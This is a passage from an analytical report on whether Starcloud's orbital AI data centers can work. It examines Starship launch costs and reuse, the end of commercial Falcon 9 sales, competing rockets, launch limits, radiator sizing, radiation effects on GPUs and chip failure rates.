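| Early full reuse | 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tons | $93 |
| Full reuse, like Falcon 9's booster | 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tons | $51 |
| Most optimistic | 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tons | $19 |

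Reuse reduces the payload because a returning stage has to carry landing fuel. Going from one flight to ten cuts the cost per kilogram by $382, but going from ten to 25 cuts it by only another $42.

Even a Starship that SpaceX throws away after one flight would cost less per kilogram than Johnston's break-even price of $500. If he is right about that price, and SpaceX sold flights at cost, Starcloud wouldn't need reuse. To meet the much lower independent break-even estimates of roughly $100 to $270, SpaceX would have to recover and refly the Ship, or sell flights with a reused booster for little profit.

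Forethought's cost estimates assume a full payload. On its latest flight, in November, Starship carried 26 next-generation Starlink satellites. By van Berkel's estimate they weigh about two tons each, so the payload was about 52 tons, a third of what the table assumes for a reusable Starship. SpaceX may not have filled the rocket for a test. But at 52 tons, early full reuse would cost $269 per kilogram instead of $93.

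Starcloud's orbit makes this worse, because a rocket heading for a dawn-dusk orbit over the poles doesn't get the push from the Earth's rotation that a rocket heading east does. By a rough calculation, Starship would carry perhaps a quarter less to that orbit, which would raise the $93 to about $124.

The cost of repairs is the other weak point. NASA's Space Shuttle also had a reusable upper stage, but technicians spent months on each one between flights, much of that time on the heat shield, and the Shuttle never became cheap to fly. If Ship's heat shield needed $20 million of work after every flight, early full reuse would cost $227 per kilogram, about the same as throwing Ship away each time. Elon Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship.

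### Why Starcloud would pay more than SpaceX's cost

All the figures in Forethought's table are costs to SpaceX. SpaceX decides what customers pay, and with Falcon 9 it kept most of the savings from reusing boosters. In 2016, before it had reused a booster, it advertised a Falcon 9 launch for $62 million. By 2024 it was reusing nearly all of its boosters, and the advertised price was about $70 million, slightly lower after inflation. A SpaceX executive said in 2020 that a flight with a reused booster cost the company about $28 million.

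A company with no close competitor can charge almost as much as its customers' next-best option costs. Starship could undercut other heavy rockets at $1,000 per kilogram, and the owner of a $300 million communications satellite would pay that. Starcloud couldn't afford it, so it needs a bulk discount.

SpaceX would have a reason to offer one. Under the $4,000 rule, Starcloud could pay about $270 per kilogram, or $40 million for a 150-ton flight. If the flight costs SpaceX $14 million, any price between those two amounts would leave both companies better off. If only the booster is reused, the flight costs $41 million and carries 180 tons, for which Starcloud could pay about $48 million. That leaves only about $7 million to share, which would disappear if the rocket carried a quarter less to the dawn-dusk orbit. Starcloud therefore nearly needs a working, reusable Ship, unless Johnston's higher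 break-even price is correct.

That reasoning depends on SpaceX having flights to spare. If it doesn't, selling one to Starcloud means leaving some of its own satellites on the ground, and SpaceX would have to charge enough to make up for what they would have earned. SpaceX also plans its own constellation of computing satellites, which it would launch at cost. So the number of Starship flights may matter more to Starcloud than the cost of each one.

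SpaceX probably wouldn't refuse to carry a competitor. It has launched broadband satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, both rivals of Starlink. But those customers bought a handful of flights on a rocket that was flying more than a hundred times a year, and Starcloud would eventually want hundreds of flights a year.

### What other rockets could change

A second cheap rocket would limit what SpaceX could charge. Blue Origin's New Glenn is the closest candidate. It carries 45 tons, enough for 15 Starcloud-3 satellites, and its booster can land. An enlarged version, the 9x4, should carry more than 70 tons. Jordan Charles, who runs the New Glenn program, told a Paris conference in September that Blue Origin wants to fly the 9x4 more than 100 times a year (Foust 2026, *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9*). Charles gave no date for reaching that rate.

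New Glenn throws away its upper stage, and Forethought reports that Blue Origin shelved its work on a reusable one in 2025. If that stage costs $30 million, as Forethought assumes a Ship does, it would add over $400 per kilogram to a 70-ton flight before any other expense. Competition from New Glenn could therefore stop SpaceX from charging $1,500 per kilogram, but it probably couldn't force the price down to $200.

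Other companies in orbital computing are turning to rockets other than SpaceX's. Google has ordered a New Glenn launch for Project Suncatcher (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). Cowboy Space is building its own rocket, the 86-meter Big Iron, to launch 20,000 orbital data centers. It aims for a first flight in late 2028 (Wall, 2026, *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*). New rockets nearly always fly later than planned, so 2030 seems more realistic.

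Stoke, the rocket start-up that NFX also backs, wants to reuse both stages of its Nova rocket. Nova is designed to carry about three tons when both stages are reused, so it could lift only one Starcloud-3 at a time. China's Long March 9 is designed to carry 150 tons, but Forethought doesn't expect it to fly before 2030, and American export rules would prevent Starcloud from using it anyway.

For now, SpaceX's competitors are pushing launch prices up. Russell (2026) reported in *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say* that they want a new pricing model as Falcon 9 winds down. Launch companies have little reason to offer discounts when they have more customers than rockets.

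### Where Starship stands in December 2026

Starship had flown 11 times by the start of 2026 and has flown four times since. In July, on Flight 13, it released working next-generation Starlink satellites for the first time, though the rocket itself didn't go into orbit (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*). Starship first reached orbit on September 28, on Flight 14, and released more Starlinks there (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*).

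Flight 15 lifted off on November 13. The Ship released its 26 satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned after 22.5 hours to its launch tower, whose arms caught it. Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, notes that the arms had caught three boosters before but never a Ship. The catch was the biggest technical advance for Starcloud's case since the March round, because every cost below $228 in Forethought's table requires SpaceX to recover the Ship.

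SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster on the same flight, but said a fuel-system alarm made it divert to the Gulf of Mexico. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, reported that the booster's engines had stopped too early. SpaceX has not yet recovered a booster of the current version, which first flew this year.

Reuse also requires flying recovered vehicles again. SpaceX has flown two boosters a second time, both of an older version, and it has never reflown a Ship. Musk says the one it caught will go on display instead of flying again, according to Wall (2026), *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*. In effect, SpaceX used up a whole Starship in November to put about 52 tons into orbit. On Forethought's figures, that cost about $1,800 per kilogram, more than Forethought's estimate of today's launch price.

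Falcon 9 is one guide to how long the rest could take. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, reflew one 15 months later and first reached ten flights with a single booster in May 2021. On that schedule, a Ship would fly for the second time in early 2028 and for the tenth in the spring of 2032. SpaceX has more experience now and has moved faster with Super Heavy, reflying a booster seven months after it first caught one. But Ship returns from orbit at a much higher speed than any booster, and its heat shield endures far harsher conditions.

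Starship flights are coming faster. Flight 14 came 66 days after Flight 13, and Flight 15 came 46 days after that. Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* that SpaceX is aiming for Flight 16 on December 16 at the earliest, 33 days after Flight 15, which would be the shortest gap yet. SpaceX is also preparing to launch from Florida and planning a site in Louisiana.

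Johnston expects Starship to open to commercial customers in 2028 or 2029, but SpaceX has not announced a date for general sales. Dominik (2026) wrote in *A New Era for Space Launch?* that it is unclear when SpaceX will even describe what an ordinary customer's satellite would need to fly on Starship. He also suggested that the company may see little use for Starship as a commercial rocket.

Starship currently releases satellites through a narrow slot that fits flat ones like Starlink's but not most commercial satellites. Starcloud-3 is meant to fit the slot, so Starcloud, unlike most customers, doesn't have to wait for the version with a larger door.

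Starcloud would still have to wait for an available Starship flight. SpaceX wants 100,000 next-generation Starlink satellites and a million computing satellites (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). At 26 per flight, as in November, the Starlinks alone would take about 3,850 flights. NASA also needs Starship for moon landings as early as 2028, and each landing will take several launches because the lander has to refuel in orbit.

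A first batch of Starcloud-3 satellites could plausibly fly in 2029, since SpaceX might sell a few early flights for the money or to show that it treats customers fairly. Regular flights at less than $270 per kilogram seem unlikely before the early 2030s.

### The end of Falcon 9

Starcloud needs Falcon 9 until Starship is available, but SpaceX is taking Falcon 9 off the market. Dominik reported in October that SpaceX no longer accepts bookings for flights after the end of 2028. According to Foust, it had already stopped reserving rideshare places beyond late 2028 or early 2029. Executives at the Paris conference told Foust privately that buying any commercial Falcon 9 launch had become effectively impossible.

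Falcon 9 will keep flying after 2028. SpaceX says in its IPO prospectus that the rocket will remain important for NASA crews and national security satellites, and Dominik expects the last flight in the early 2030s. Dina's August claim that Falcon 9 retires in 2028 was therefore true only for customers like Starcloud.

SpaceX is withdrawing Falcon 9 even though the rocket flew 165 times in 2025 and customers want more flights. One reason is limited space on the ground, as SpaceX is turning launch sites in Florida over to Starship. Another, according to SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, is that the company caught older launch companies "flatfooted" and wants to replace its own products before someone else does.

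Starcloud has booked places for its two Starcloud-2 satellites on rideshare flights in 2027. Both should reach orbit before the booking window closes, but the margin is shrinking. The launch was due in October 2026, so it has already slipped by at least three months, and Starcloud seems not to have given a firmer date since August. A further delay of a year or more would push the launch toward the end of the window.

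The wind-down also weakens Starcloud's fallback plan of relying on income from edge contracts if Starship is late, because the small satellites for that work mostly fly on Falcon 9 rideshares. If Starship slips to 2031, Starcloud would have to get through 2029 and 2030 with few or no rideshares available.

Starcloud could turn to brokers, which buy whole rockets and resell space on them. Portal Space Systems, a spacecraft maker, signed for a Falcon 9 in August and is selling the space it doesn't need. EnduroSat, a satellite manufacturer, has reserved two New Glenn launches from 2029 for its customers, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Launch Is the Constraint* (2026). Exolaunch, the broker that EQT agreed to buy, might also help. These options would probably cost more than a SpaceX rideshare, but edge customers who pay a thousand times the ground price could cover the difference.

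The alternatives are less reliable than Falcon 9. A Vulcan, the main rocket of United Launch Alliance, failed ten minutes after liftoff on November 15 and destroyed 40 Amazon satellites. New Glenn was out of service in late October while Blue Origin repaired its launch pad.

Starcloud anticipated the shortage and listed "procurement of future launch allocation" among the uses of the $250 million it raised in August. At $500 per kilogram, a full Starship costs $75 million, so the round would pay for three flights carrying 30 megawatts of satellites, with little left to build them. At today's $1,500 per kilogram, it would pay for one flight. The money is enough for deposits on future launches, if SpaceX accepts them.

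### 1,760 flights

The full constellation of 88,000 satellites would take 1,760 Starship flights at 50 satellites per flight. It would weigh 264,000 tons, so launching it at $500 per kilogram would cost $132 billion. Building it would cost another $88 billion, for a total of $220 billion. If Starship carries a quarter less to the dawn-dusk orbit, the number of flights rises to about 2,350.

Replacing every satellite after five years would take 352 flights a year. Those flights would cost $26 billion a year at launch prices of $500 per kilogram, or $5.3 billion at $100 per kilogram. The constellation would earn $4.6 billion a year by selling power at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

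American regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, 25 from Texas and 120 from two sites in Florida. If Starcloud bought every launch, it would still take 12 years to launch 88,000 satellites. The first satellites would burn up long before the last reached orbit, so Starcloud could keep at most about 36,000 in service.

Forethought calculates that 145 launches could carry only about 0.5 gigawatts a year, compared with 1.45 gigawatts by Starcloud's numbers. The estimates differ because Forethought assumes the satellites weigh about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, while Starcloud plans for 15.

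Forethought thinks the limit probably won't hold back orbital computing, because the current administration favors the space industry and has ordered agencies to speed up launch reviews. That seems right for an increase to several hundred launches, but thousands would be different because every launch closes airspace and makes noise that people can hear for miles. Forethought warns that a hundredfold increase could provoke new opposition. Starcloud would then face the same kind of local resistance that data centers face on the ground.

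Forethought describes two scenarios for the start of the 2030s. In the slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030. In 2031, SpaceX has 18 Starships that each fly every six days, for a total of 1,095 flights that year. They carry about 4 gigawatts of data centers, compared with the 100 gigawatts of new data centers that forecasters expect on the ground by 2030. In the fast scenario, Starship is rapidly reusable by 2027, and at least 48 Starships make more than 10,000 flights in what appears to be 2028. Up to 100 gigawatts of data centers are in orbit by the end of 2030.

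Starship began launching next-generation Starlinks in 2026, as the fast scenario required. But that scenario also requires SpaceX to go from four flights in 2026 to 10,000 a year around 2028, two years before Musk's own target date, and Musk's dates are usually too early. The slow scenario looks more realistic, but it still requires more than seven times as many launches as regulators now allow.

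Starcloud would get only some of these flights. Suppose it gets one in ten, which is generous given SpaceX's own plans:

| Starship flights a year | Satellites Starcloud could keep in orbit | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (one every 33 days) | 275 | 55 megawatts |
| 145 (current limit) | 3,600 | 0.7 gigawatts |
| 1,095 (slow scenario in 2031) | 27,000 | 5.5 gigawatts |
| 10,000 (fast scenario, and Musk's target for 2030) | 88,000, the full constellation | 17.6 gigawatts |

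An investor who bought in March 2026 and held for eight years would sell in early 2034. If the slow scenario's 1,095 flights a year continued from 2031, and Starcloud got a tenth of them, it would have about 16,000 satellites by then, with a combined capacity of 3.3 gigawatts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for power and hosting together, Starcloud would earn about $4.3 billion a year. At five times revenue, it would be worth roughly $22 billion. If the investor required the illustrative return of 30% a year, that outcome would have to be more than 80% likely to justify the March price.

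## Whether AI chips can be cooled and kept working in orbit

Even if launches become very cheap, Starcloud has to keep its chips cool and working for five years without a repair visit. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the company spends about 70% of its engineering time on heat and the other 30% on making the chips reliable. He also called heat "pretty easily solvable" and said the chips' failure rate was probably the most significant issue, though few people talk about it. The evidence mostly supports his view that chip failures are a bigger problem than heat.

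### Shedding heat in a vacuum

A thermos flask keeps coffee hot because the gap between its walls holds almost no air to carry the heat away. The vacuum around a satellite insulates it in the same way, so its heat can leave only as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the heat shed in watts, A is the radiating surface in square meters, and T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. ε is the emissivity, the heat the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would radiate at the same temperature. White radiator paint has an emissivity of about 0.9.

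Nearly all of Starcloud-3's 200 kilowatts will become heat. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so at 330 kelvins (57°C) each square meter radiates 2 × 0.9 × σ × 330⁴, or about 1,210 watts, where 0.9 is the panel's emissivity and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. Starcloud-3 would therefore need about 165 square meters of panel, or about 100 at 373 kelvins (100°C).

The panel also absorbs some heat from the sun and the Earth. Forethought estimates 137 watts per square meter for a white panel with one side facing the sun, which increases the area as follows:

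| Radiator temperature | Panel area for 200 kW | With absorbed heat |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 266 m² | 325 m² |
| 40°C | 204 m² | 238 m² |
| 57°C | 165 m² | 186 m² |
| 100°C | 101 m² | 109 m² |

Forethought's estimate is probably a little low for a panel in that position. White paint reflects sunlight, but it absorbs infrared light from the Earth as readily as it emits its own. Correcting for that would raise the estimate from 186 square meters to about 195. But the sun always shines from the same side in a dawn-dusk orbit, so Starcloud could keep the radiator edge-on to it and avoid most of the sunlight.

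These radiator areas are large for a three-ton satellite, but the solar array has to be much larger. A square meter of array produces roughly 200 watts by Forethought's figures for Starlink and 400 by van Berkel's, so 200 kilowatts takes 500 to 1,000 square meters. If Starcloud can unfold an array that large, the radiator's size is plausible too. The radiator is harder to build, though, because it needs pipes full of liquid instead of just wires.

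Better surfaces won't shrink the radiator much. Fraunhofer's *Efficiently Cooling Satellite Components in Space* (2026) describes how a German research institute roughens metal parts with very short laser pulses so that they emit more heat. This helps bare metal, which emits heat poorly, but a radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 could emit at most 11% more heat at the same temperature. Starcloud can gain far more by running the radiator hotter.

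### Why the chips limit the temperature

The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a radiator that is 10% hotter (in kelvins) sheds 46% more. Starcloud would therefore like to run its radiators as hot as possible, but heat flows only from hot to cold, so without extra machinery the radiators have to be cooler than the chips. The temperature drops a few degrees at each step, from the chip to its metal plate, from the plate to the liquid, and from the liquid to the radiator panel.

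Running the chips hotter would help the radiator, but modern GPUs slow themselves down at about 83 to 85°C, and Johnston says hot chips don't last as long. The cooling liquid is usually 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chips, and Forethought concludes that its useful limit is 40 to 60°C. Turyshev considers radiator temperatures of up to 400 kelvins (127°C), but points out that even 350 kelvins is 77°C, before adding the temperature differences between chip and panel.

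Some optimistic estimates assume that the radiator is as hot as the chips. Elon Musk has said that GPUs are designed to run at 370 kelvins, and van Berkel used that temperature for the radiator. He found that a Starlink satellite producing 40 kilowatts would need 19 square meters of two-sided panel. At 330 kelvins and an emissivity of 0.9, it would need about 33. Van Berkel noted that the radiators on real Starlinks look two to three times smaller than he calculated. This is probably because the satellites produce less power than he assumed, so they are weak evidence that anyone has already cooled this much computing in orbit.

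Johnston's other idea is a heat pump, the machine inside a refrigerator. It could take liquid from the chips at 60°C and deliver the heat to a radiator at 100°C. The pump needs power, however, and that power becomes heat that the radiator also has to shed. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum:

200 kW × (373 − 333) ÷ 333 ≈ 24 kW

A real heat pump might need twice as much power, or 48 kilowatts. The radiator would then have to shed 248 kilowatts at 100°C, which takes 126 square meters instead of the 159 needed at 60°C. Using Forethought's figure of 3.6 kilograms per square meter, including pipes, the smaller radiator would save about 120 kilograms. But the extra solar panels would weigh about 400 kilograms, even in the lighter of Forethought's designs, and the pump would add more weight.

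Forethought also concluded that heat pumps seem to add more difficulty than benefit. They would save weight only if radiators weighed more than roughly 12 kilograms per square meter, which is much heavier than Forethought expects. A better reason to include one might be to keep the chips cooler so that they last longer.

### How heavy the radiator would be

The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, Starcloud-3's radiator would weigh 15 tons, five times the planned weight of the entire satellite. Critics who call cooling a fatal flaw are often thinking of the station. Xavier Roser of the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space told O'Callaghan that orbital data centers will need large radiators too.

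The station's radiators are a poor guide to the weight, though, because engineers designed them in the 1990s for a crewed laboratory, and the ammonia in them leaves at about −40°C. Forethought calculates that a radiator running at 20 to 40°C sheds 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat from the same area. Lighter materials would have to provide the remaining five- to eightfold improvement, with thin carbon-fiber panels replacing metal ones.

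| Radiator | Heat shed per kilogram | Weight for Starcloud-3 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 13 W | 15 tons | In use for decades |
| Turyshev's main example | 80 W of computing | 2.5 tons | Calculation |
| NASA carbon composite | About 90 W | 2.2 tons | Panels tested on the ground |
| Forethought, 20°C | 175 W | 1.1 tons | Calculation |
| Forethought, 40°C and thinner | 360 W | 0.6 tons | Calculation |

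Nobody has flown a radiator like Forethought's at the size an orbital data center needs. Forethought also partly inferred the figure for NASA's composite. Engineers at the agency's Marshall center found that the composite performed about seven times as well per kilogram as ordinary metal fins, and Forethought applied that ratio to the station's radiators.

Turyshev's estimate of the radiator's weight is much higher than Forethought's, perhaps partly because he counts radiating surface rather than panel area. He needs 2,500 square meters of surface per megawatt of computing, or 500 for Starcloud-3. A panel that radiates from both sides would need half that area, about 250 square meters. This is still more than the 165 in the simple calculation, because he includes absorbed heat, parts of the satellite that block the radiator's view of space, and 25% extra power for pumps and other equipment.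 His weight works out at 5 kilograms per square meter of surface. If that were instead the weight per square meter of two-sided panel, his radiator would weigh about 1.3 tons, close to Forethought's heavier one.

He also has good reasons to allow some extra weight. Small meteoroids and bits of debris can puncture the coolant pipes, and the expected number of punctures grows with the radiator's area and its time in orbit. A radiator large enough to average one puncture in five years has a 37% chance of having none in that time, and one twice as large has a 14% chance. Designers therefore divide a big radiator into sections with valves, so that a leak disables one section instead of the whole satellite. Forethought found no confirmed Starlink failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, but a particle too small to disable a Starlink satellite could still pierce a thin coolant pipe.

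Starcloud-3 has little weight to spare for any of these radiators. Even with the lightest solar array and the 0.6-ton radiator, it would weigh about 16 kilograms per kilowatt instead of 15.

Cooling matters less to the total cost. Forethought estimates that radiators make up 4.5% of that cost when launch costs $250 per kilogram and about 2% at $100, both less than data centers on Earth spend on cooling over a similar period. In its worst case, radiators make up 60% of the satellite's weight, roughly what the station's panels would weigh if Starcloud ran them warm. They would then add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at $250 per kilogram and $3.5 billion at $100, compared with about $3 billion for cooling on Earth. Even old-fashioned radiators would therefore be affordable if launch became cheap enough, though they could rule out the whole business if it stays expensive.

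### From melting material to a radiator that unfolds

We can learn almost nothing about radiators from Starcloud-1, because a melting material absorbed its heat. Starcloud doesn't seem to have published what the material was or how much it used. For example, ten kilograms of paraffin wax would absorb about 2 million joules as it melted, enough to cool a 500-watt chip for a little over an hour. The chip would then have to stop while the wax slowly released its heat and hardened.

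Using wax was sensible for a small, cheap test, but it can't work for a data center. A satellite that produces heat day and night has to shed that heat through its surface, however much wax it carries.

In Starcloud-2, a liquid will run past custom heat sinks beside the GPUs and out to the unfolding radiator. The vacuum-chamber tests Johnston reported are good evidence that this system can shed the heat, because a chamber can reproduce the vacuum and cold of space. They are weaker evidence that a big, light structure will unfold properly without gravity, or that its joints won't leak after the shaking of a launch and years in sunlight.

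According to Johnston, Starcloud's hires include someone who designed the thermal system for Europa Clipper, NASA's largest deep-space probe, and the former lead thermal engineer for Amazon's broadband satellites. Those spacecraft shed far less heat than Starcloud-3 will, but the skills should carry over.

Starcloud-2 produces 8 kilowatts of heat, which takes about 7 square meters of radiator panel at 57°C to shed. Starcloud-3 will need about 25 times as much panel. Johnston calls this step "pretty simple", and the area needed does grow in proportion to the heat. But the engineering may get harder, because a bigger radiator has longer pipes, needs stronger pumps and is more likely to be hit by debris. If Starcloud-2 works in 2027, investors will know that the company can build a radiator, but not whether it can build one 25 times larger that weighs half a ton.

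### Damage from radiation

The Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons in belts around the planet, and satellites in low orbits pass through their lower edge. Other particles come from the sun and more distant sources. Some of the damage builds up slowly, as particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers and its transistors begin to leak current and eventually stop working. Engineers measure this exposure in rads, a unit of absorbed energy.

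Google has published the most useful radiation test of an AI chip. Its engineers put one of the company's TPUs in a beam of 67-megaelectronvolt protons to simulate years in orbit. They expected a chip behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years, according to van Berkel. Forethought reports that the TPU's memory first malfunctioned at 2,000 rads, and that nothing failed permanently up to 15,000. NASA has also exposed Nvidia GPUs to 6,000 rads without a permanent failure.

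Google's margin looks comfortable, but its 750 rads are for an altitude of about 550 kilometers, and Starcloud has asked the FCC for orbits between 600 and 850. The dose from trapped protons grows roughly tenfold for every 300 kilometers of altitude. The figure for thinner shielding in this table comes from Turyshev and the others from Forethought:

| Altitude | Aluminum shielding | Dose over five years |
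|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 10 mm | About 250 rads |
| 550 km | 10 mm | About 750 rads |
| 600 km | About 3.5 mm | About 5,000 rads |
| 800 km | 10 mm | 5,000 to 10,000 rads |

Within one or two years at 800 kilometers, a chip like Google's would reach the radiation dose at which the Google chip's memory malfunctioned. At 600 kilometers with thick shielding, the five-year dose should be about 1,100 rads. Starcloud therefore has a strong reason to fill its lower orbits first. Dead satellites also fall out of those orbits sooner.

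Thick shielding costs little to launch compared with the price of the chips it protects. In Forethought's example, launching a 20-millimeter aluminum shell costs about $200,000 at $500 per kilogram and protects $9 million of chips. But the shell weighs 400 kilograms, which would take up 13% of Starcloud-3's three tons.

### Bit flips and what Starcloud has measured

A single particle can also flip a bit in memory, turning a 0 into a 1, without harming the hardware. Forethought estimates that a GPU like the H100 suffers hundreds of flips a day in low orbit. Nearly all are harmless because the memory stores about one check bit for every eight bits of data, which lets it find and repair a single error. Errors too big to repair should happen 0.01 to 0.1 times per GPU per year, or about one to twelve times a year on a satellite with 120 GPUs.

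Johnston argues that uncorrected bit flips rarely matter for AI. A chatbot asked twice for a poem will write two different poems of the same quality, he reasons, so a small random change does no damage. This is mostly right for inference, because neural networks tolerate a little noise and the operator can reload a clean copy of the model at any time. Google measured about one uncorrectable error per 10 million requests, far below the rate at which chatbots make mistakes on their own. But a flip in the software that runs the chip can crash it, and a wrong answer may matter more to a military customer locating a ship than to someone asking for a poem.

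The more dangerous event is a latch-up, in which a particle creates a short circuit inside a chip. The chip can burn out unless something cuts the power very quickly. Heavy ions cause latch-ups more easily than protons do, so tests with protons alone are not enough. Starcloud ran two rounds of tests at a proton accelerator in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Johnston says that 24 hours in the beam can simulate five years of radiation, and that the results guide the choice of shielding and software. He won't share the results because he considers them the company's core intellectual property, so outsiders have to rely on Google's results for a different chip.

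Johnston reported that the H100 in orbit had not needed a single restart because of a fault in the chip itself. He was less satisfied with the power supply and the solid-state drives. An ordinary data center GPU survived the launch and worked, which is good news, but one chip over a few months is very weak evidence about failure rates. A chip with a 9% chance of failing each year would survive four months 97% of the time, and even one with a 50% chance would do so 79% of the time. The H100 also can't run continuously on that satellite, so it has had less wear than a chip in a data center. One of the other four GPUs on board, the A6000, failed during the launch.

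Severe solar storms are a rarer danger. Forethought expects the worst kind every 150 to 500 years, which makes the chance of one during a satellite's five-year life about 1% to 3%. Such a storm could temporarily overwhelm error correction, damage the solar panels and increase drag. Spare satellites in the same orbits would offer little protection, because the storm would hit the whole constellation at once.

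### Nvidia's computers for space

Starcloud may be able to buy some of the protection it needs. Nvidia (2026) announced its Space-1 module on March 16, two weeks before the funding round, and said the module's GPU delivers up to 25 times as much AI computing as an H100. It also named Starcloud as one of six companies using its products for space missions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) described the six as having already deployed the platform, but also reported that the module had no release date, so the companies were presumably flying or preparing older Nvidia chips.

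Nvidia has since moved to a much larger system, announcing in August that SpaceX's first Starmind satellite would carry an adapted version of the NVL72, its standard rack of 72 linked GPUs (Nvidia, 2026). On December 1 it introduced a machine of this kind as a product called Kyber Galaxy, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It is one-third the size and weight of the Earth version, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Udinmwen reported in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (2026) that the first is due to launch with SpaceX in 2027. Nvidia's space products page now offers Kyber Galaxy for orbital data centers, and it is unclear what will happen to the smaller Space-1 module that Starcloud has been working on with Nvidia.

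*Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) gives the weight of one Kyber Galaxy as roughly half a metric ton. If that is accurate, it would take up about a sixth of Starcloud-3's weight. The article also says the hardware tolerates radiation, recovers from bit flips, and has no cables. However, "radiation-tolerant" is vague, and Nvidia doesn't seem to have published a dose limit or an expected failure rate.

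Nvidia's involvement makes it more likely that AI chips will work in orbit, because Nvidia knows its own designs and can change them, while Starcloud could not afford to redesign a GPU. But much of Starcloud's know-how is in protecting standard chips, and that will be worth less if anyone can buy chips that need less protection.

### Chips that nobody can replace

On Earth, technicians replace chips that fail. Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Forethought uses this record to estimate a failure rate of roughly 9% a year. Counting all 419 failures would give 17% a year, so the 9% must leave many out, probably faults in software, cables and other parts. The 9% could be too high for orbit if a restart would have fixed some of the chips. It could also be too low, since nobody can replace a bad cable in orbit either.

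If 9% of chips fail each year, a satellite that starts with 100 has 62 working after five years (100 × 0.91⁵), a loss of 38%. The power, cooling and launch capacity that Starcloud bought for the failed chips goes to waste. Forethought's totals for orbit include 38% extra spending to account for this waste, or about $2.6 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram.

The estimate of 38% more hardware per hour of computing is probably somewhat too high, because the chips fail gradually. On average, about 80% of them are working over the satellite's five years, so each hour of computing uses 25% more hardware. However, large models run on several linked GPUs at once, and one failed chip can leave the others idle unless the operator keeps spares.

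A single fault can also disable a whole satellite. Forethought attributes about a fifth of spacecraft failures to the systems that control which way a satellite points, most often their reaction wheels. Starcloud-3 will have only one. Good wheels last 15 years or more, but a broken wheel or a leaking main pipe could disable all 120 or so GPUs. Johnston plans backups for critical systems but no repair robots, at least for the first few generations. He thinks a 200-kilowatt satellite is too small to be worth a visit.

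Forethought's figures support Johnston's warning that a 10% higher failure rate would cancel the energy savings. The computers cost $25,600 per kilowatt, so losing 10% of them would cost $2,560 per kilowatt. Johnston compares energy at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in orbit with 8 cents on Earth. Over five years of continuous use, that 5-cent difference saves about $2,190 per kilowatt.

It isn't clear what he means by 10%, however, and the answer makes a big difference:

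| Meaning of "10% higher" | Extra chips lost in five years | Cost per kilowatt | Share of the energy savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% fail each year instead of 9% | 3% | $780 | 35% |
| One more chip in ten fails over five years | 10% | $2,560 | 117% |
| 19% fail each year instead of 9% | 28% | $7,050 | 322% |

A 10% higher failure rate usually means what the top row shows, which would leave most of the energy savings intact. These costs are also on the high side, because they include the full price of a chip even if it fails after several years of useful work. But failures at the bottom row's level would threaten more than the energy savings, costing about as much per kilowatt as launching Starcloud-3 at $500 per kilogram.

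Chips may last longer in orbit than on Earth, because a satellite has no dust or humidity and its temperature hardly changes in constant sunlight. Microsoft sealed several hundred servers in a tank of nitrogen on the seabed off Scotland for two years, and they failed one-eighth as often as similar servers on land. Those servers used less power and produced less heat than modern GPUs, and they were not exposed to the radiation found in orbit. Still, the result suggests that people, oxygen and changing temperatures cause many of the failures on Earth. Starcloud can also run new chips hard for a few weeks before launch and remove those that fail.

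Chip failures would allow a lighter satellite. Forethought's solar arrays are 52% larger than needed at launch, because cheap panels lose about 8% of their output a year and the array must still supply full power in the fifth year. If 9% of the chips fail each year, power demand falls about as fast as supply, and most of the extra panels are unnecessary. The lightest array would then weigh 5.6 kilograms per kilowatt instead of 8.4, and the satellite could weigh about 13 kilograms per kilowatt, within Johnston's target of 15. This may be the most believable way to build a 200-kilowatt satellite that weighs three tons, but customers would be buying a machine that loses more than a third of its capacity by the end of the fifth year.

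Nobody will know the true failure rate for several years. Starcloud would have to monitor about 4,400 chips for a year to distinguish a 9.9% annual failure rate from 9% with reasonable confidence. With that many chips, the higher rate would cause about 40 extra failures, enough to stand out from chance. At 120 GPUs per satellite, that takes 37 Starcloud-3 satellites, or three-quarters of a full Starship load. If chips in orbit failed twice as often as on Earth, the 72 GPUs of a single Kyber Galaxy would probably be enough to detect it within a year, if SpaceX published the result.

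## Who would pay for computing in orbit, and for what work

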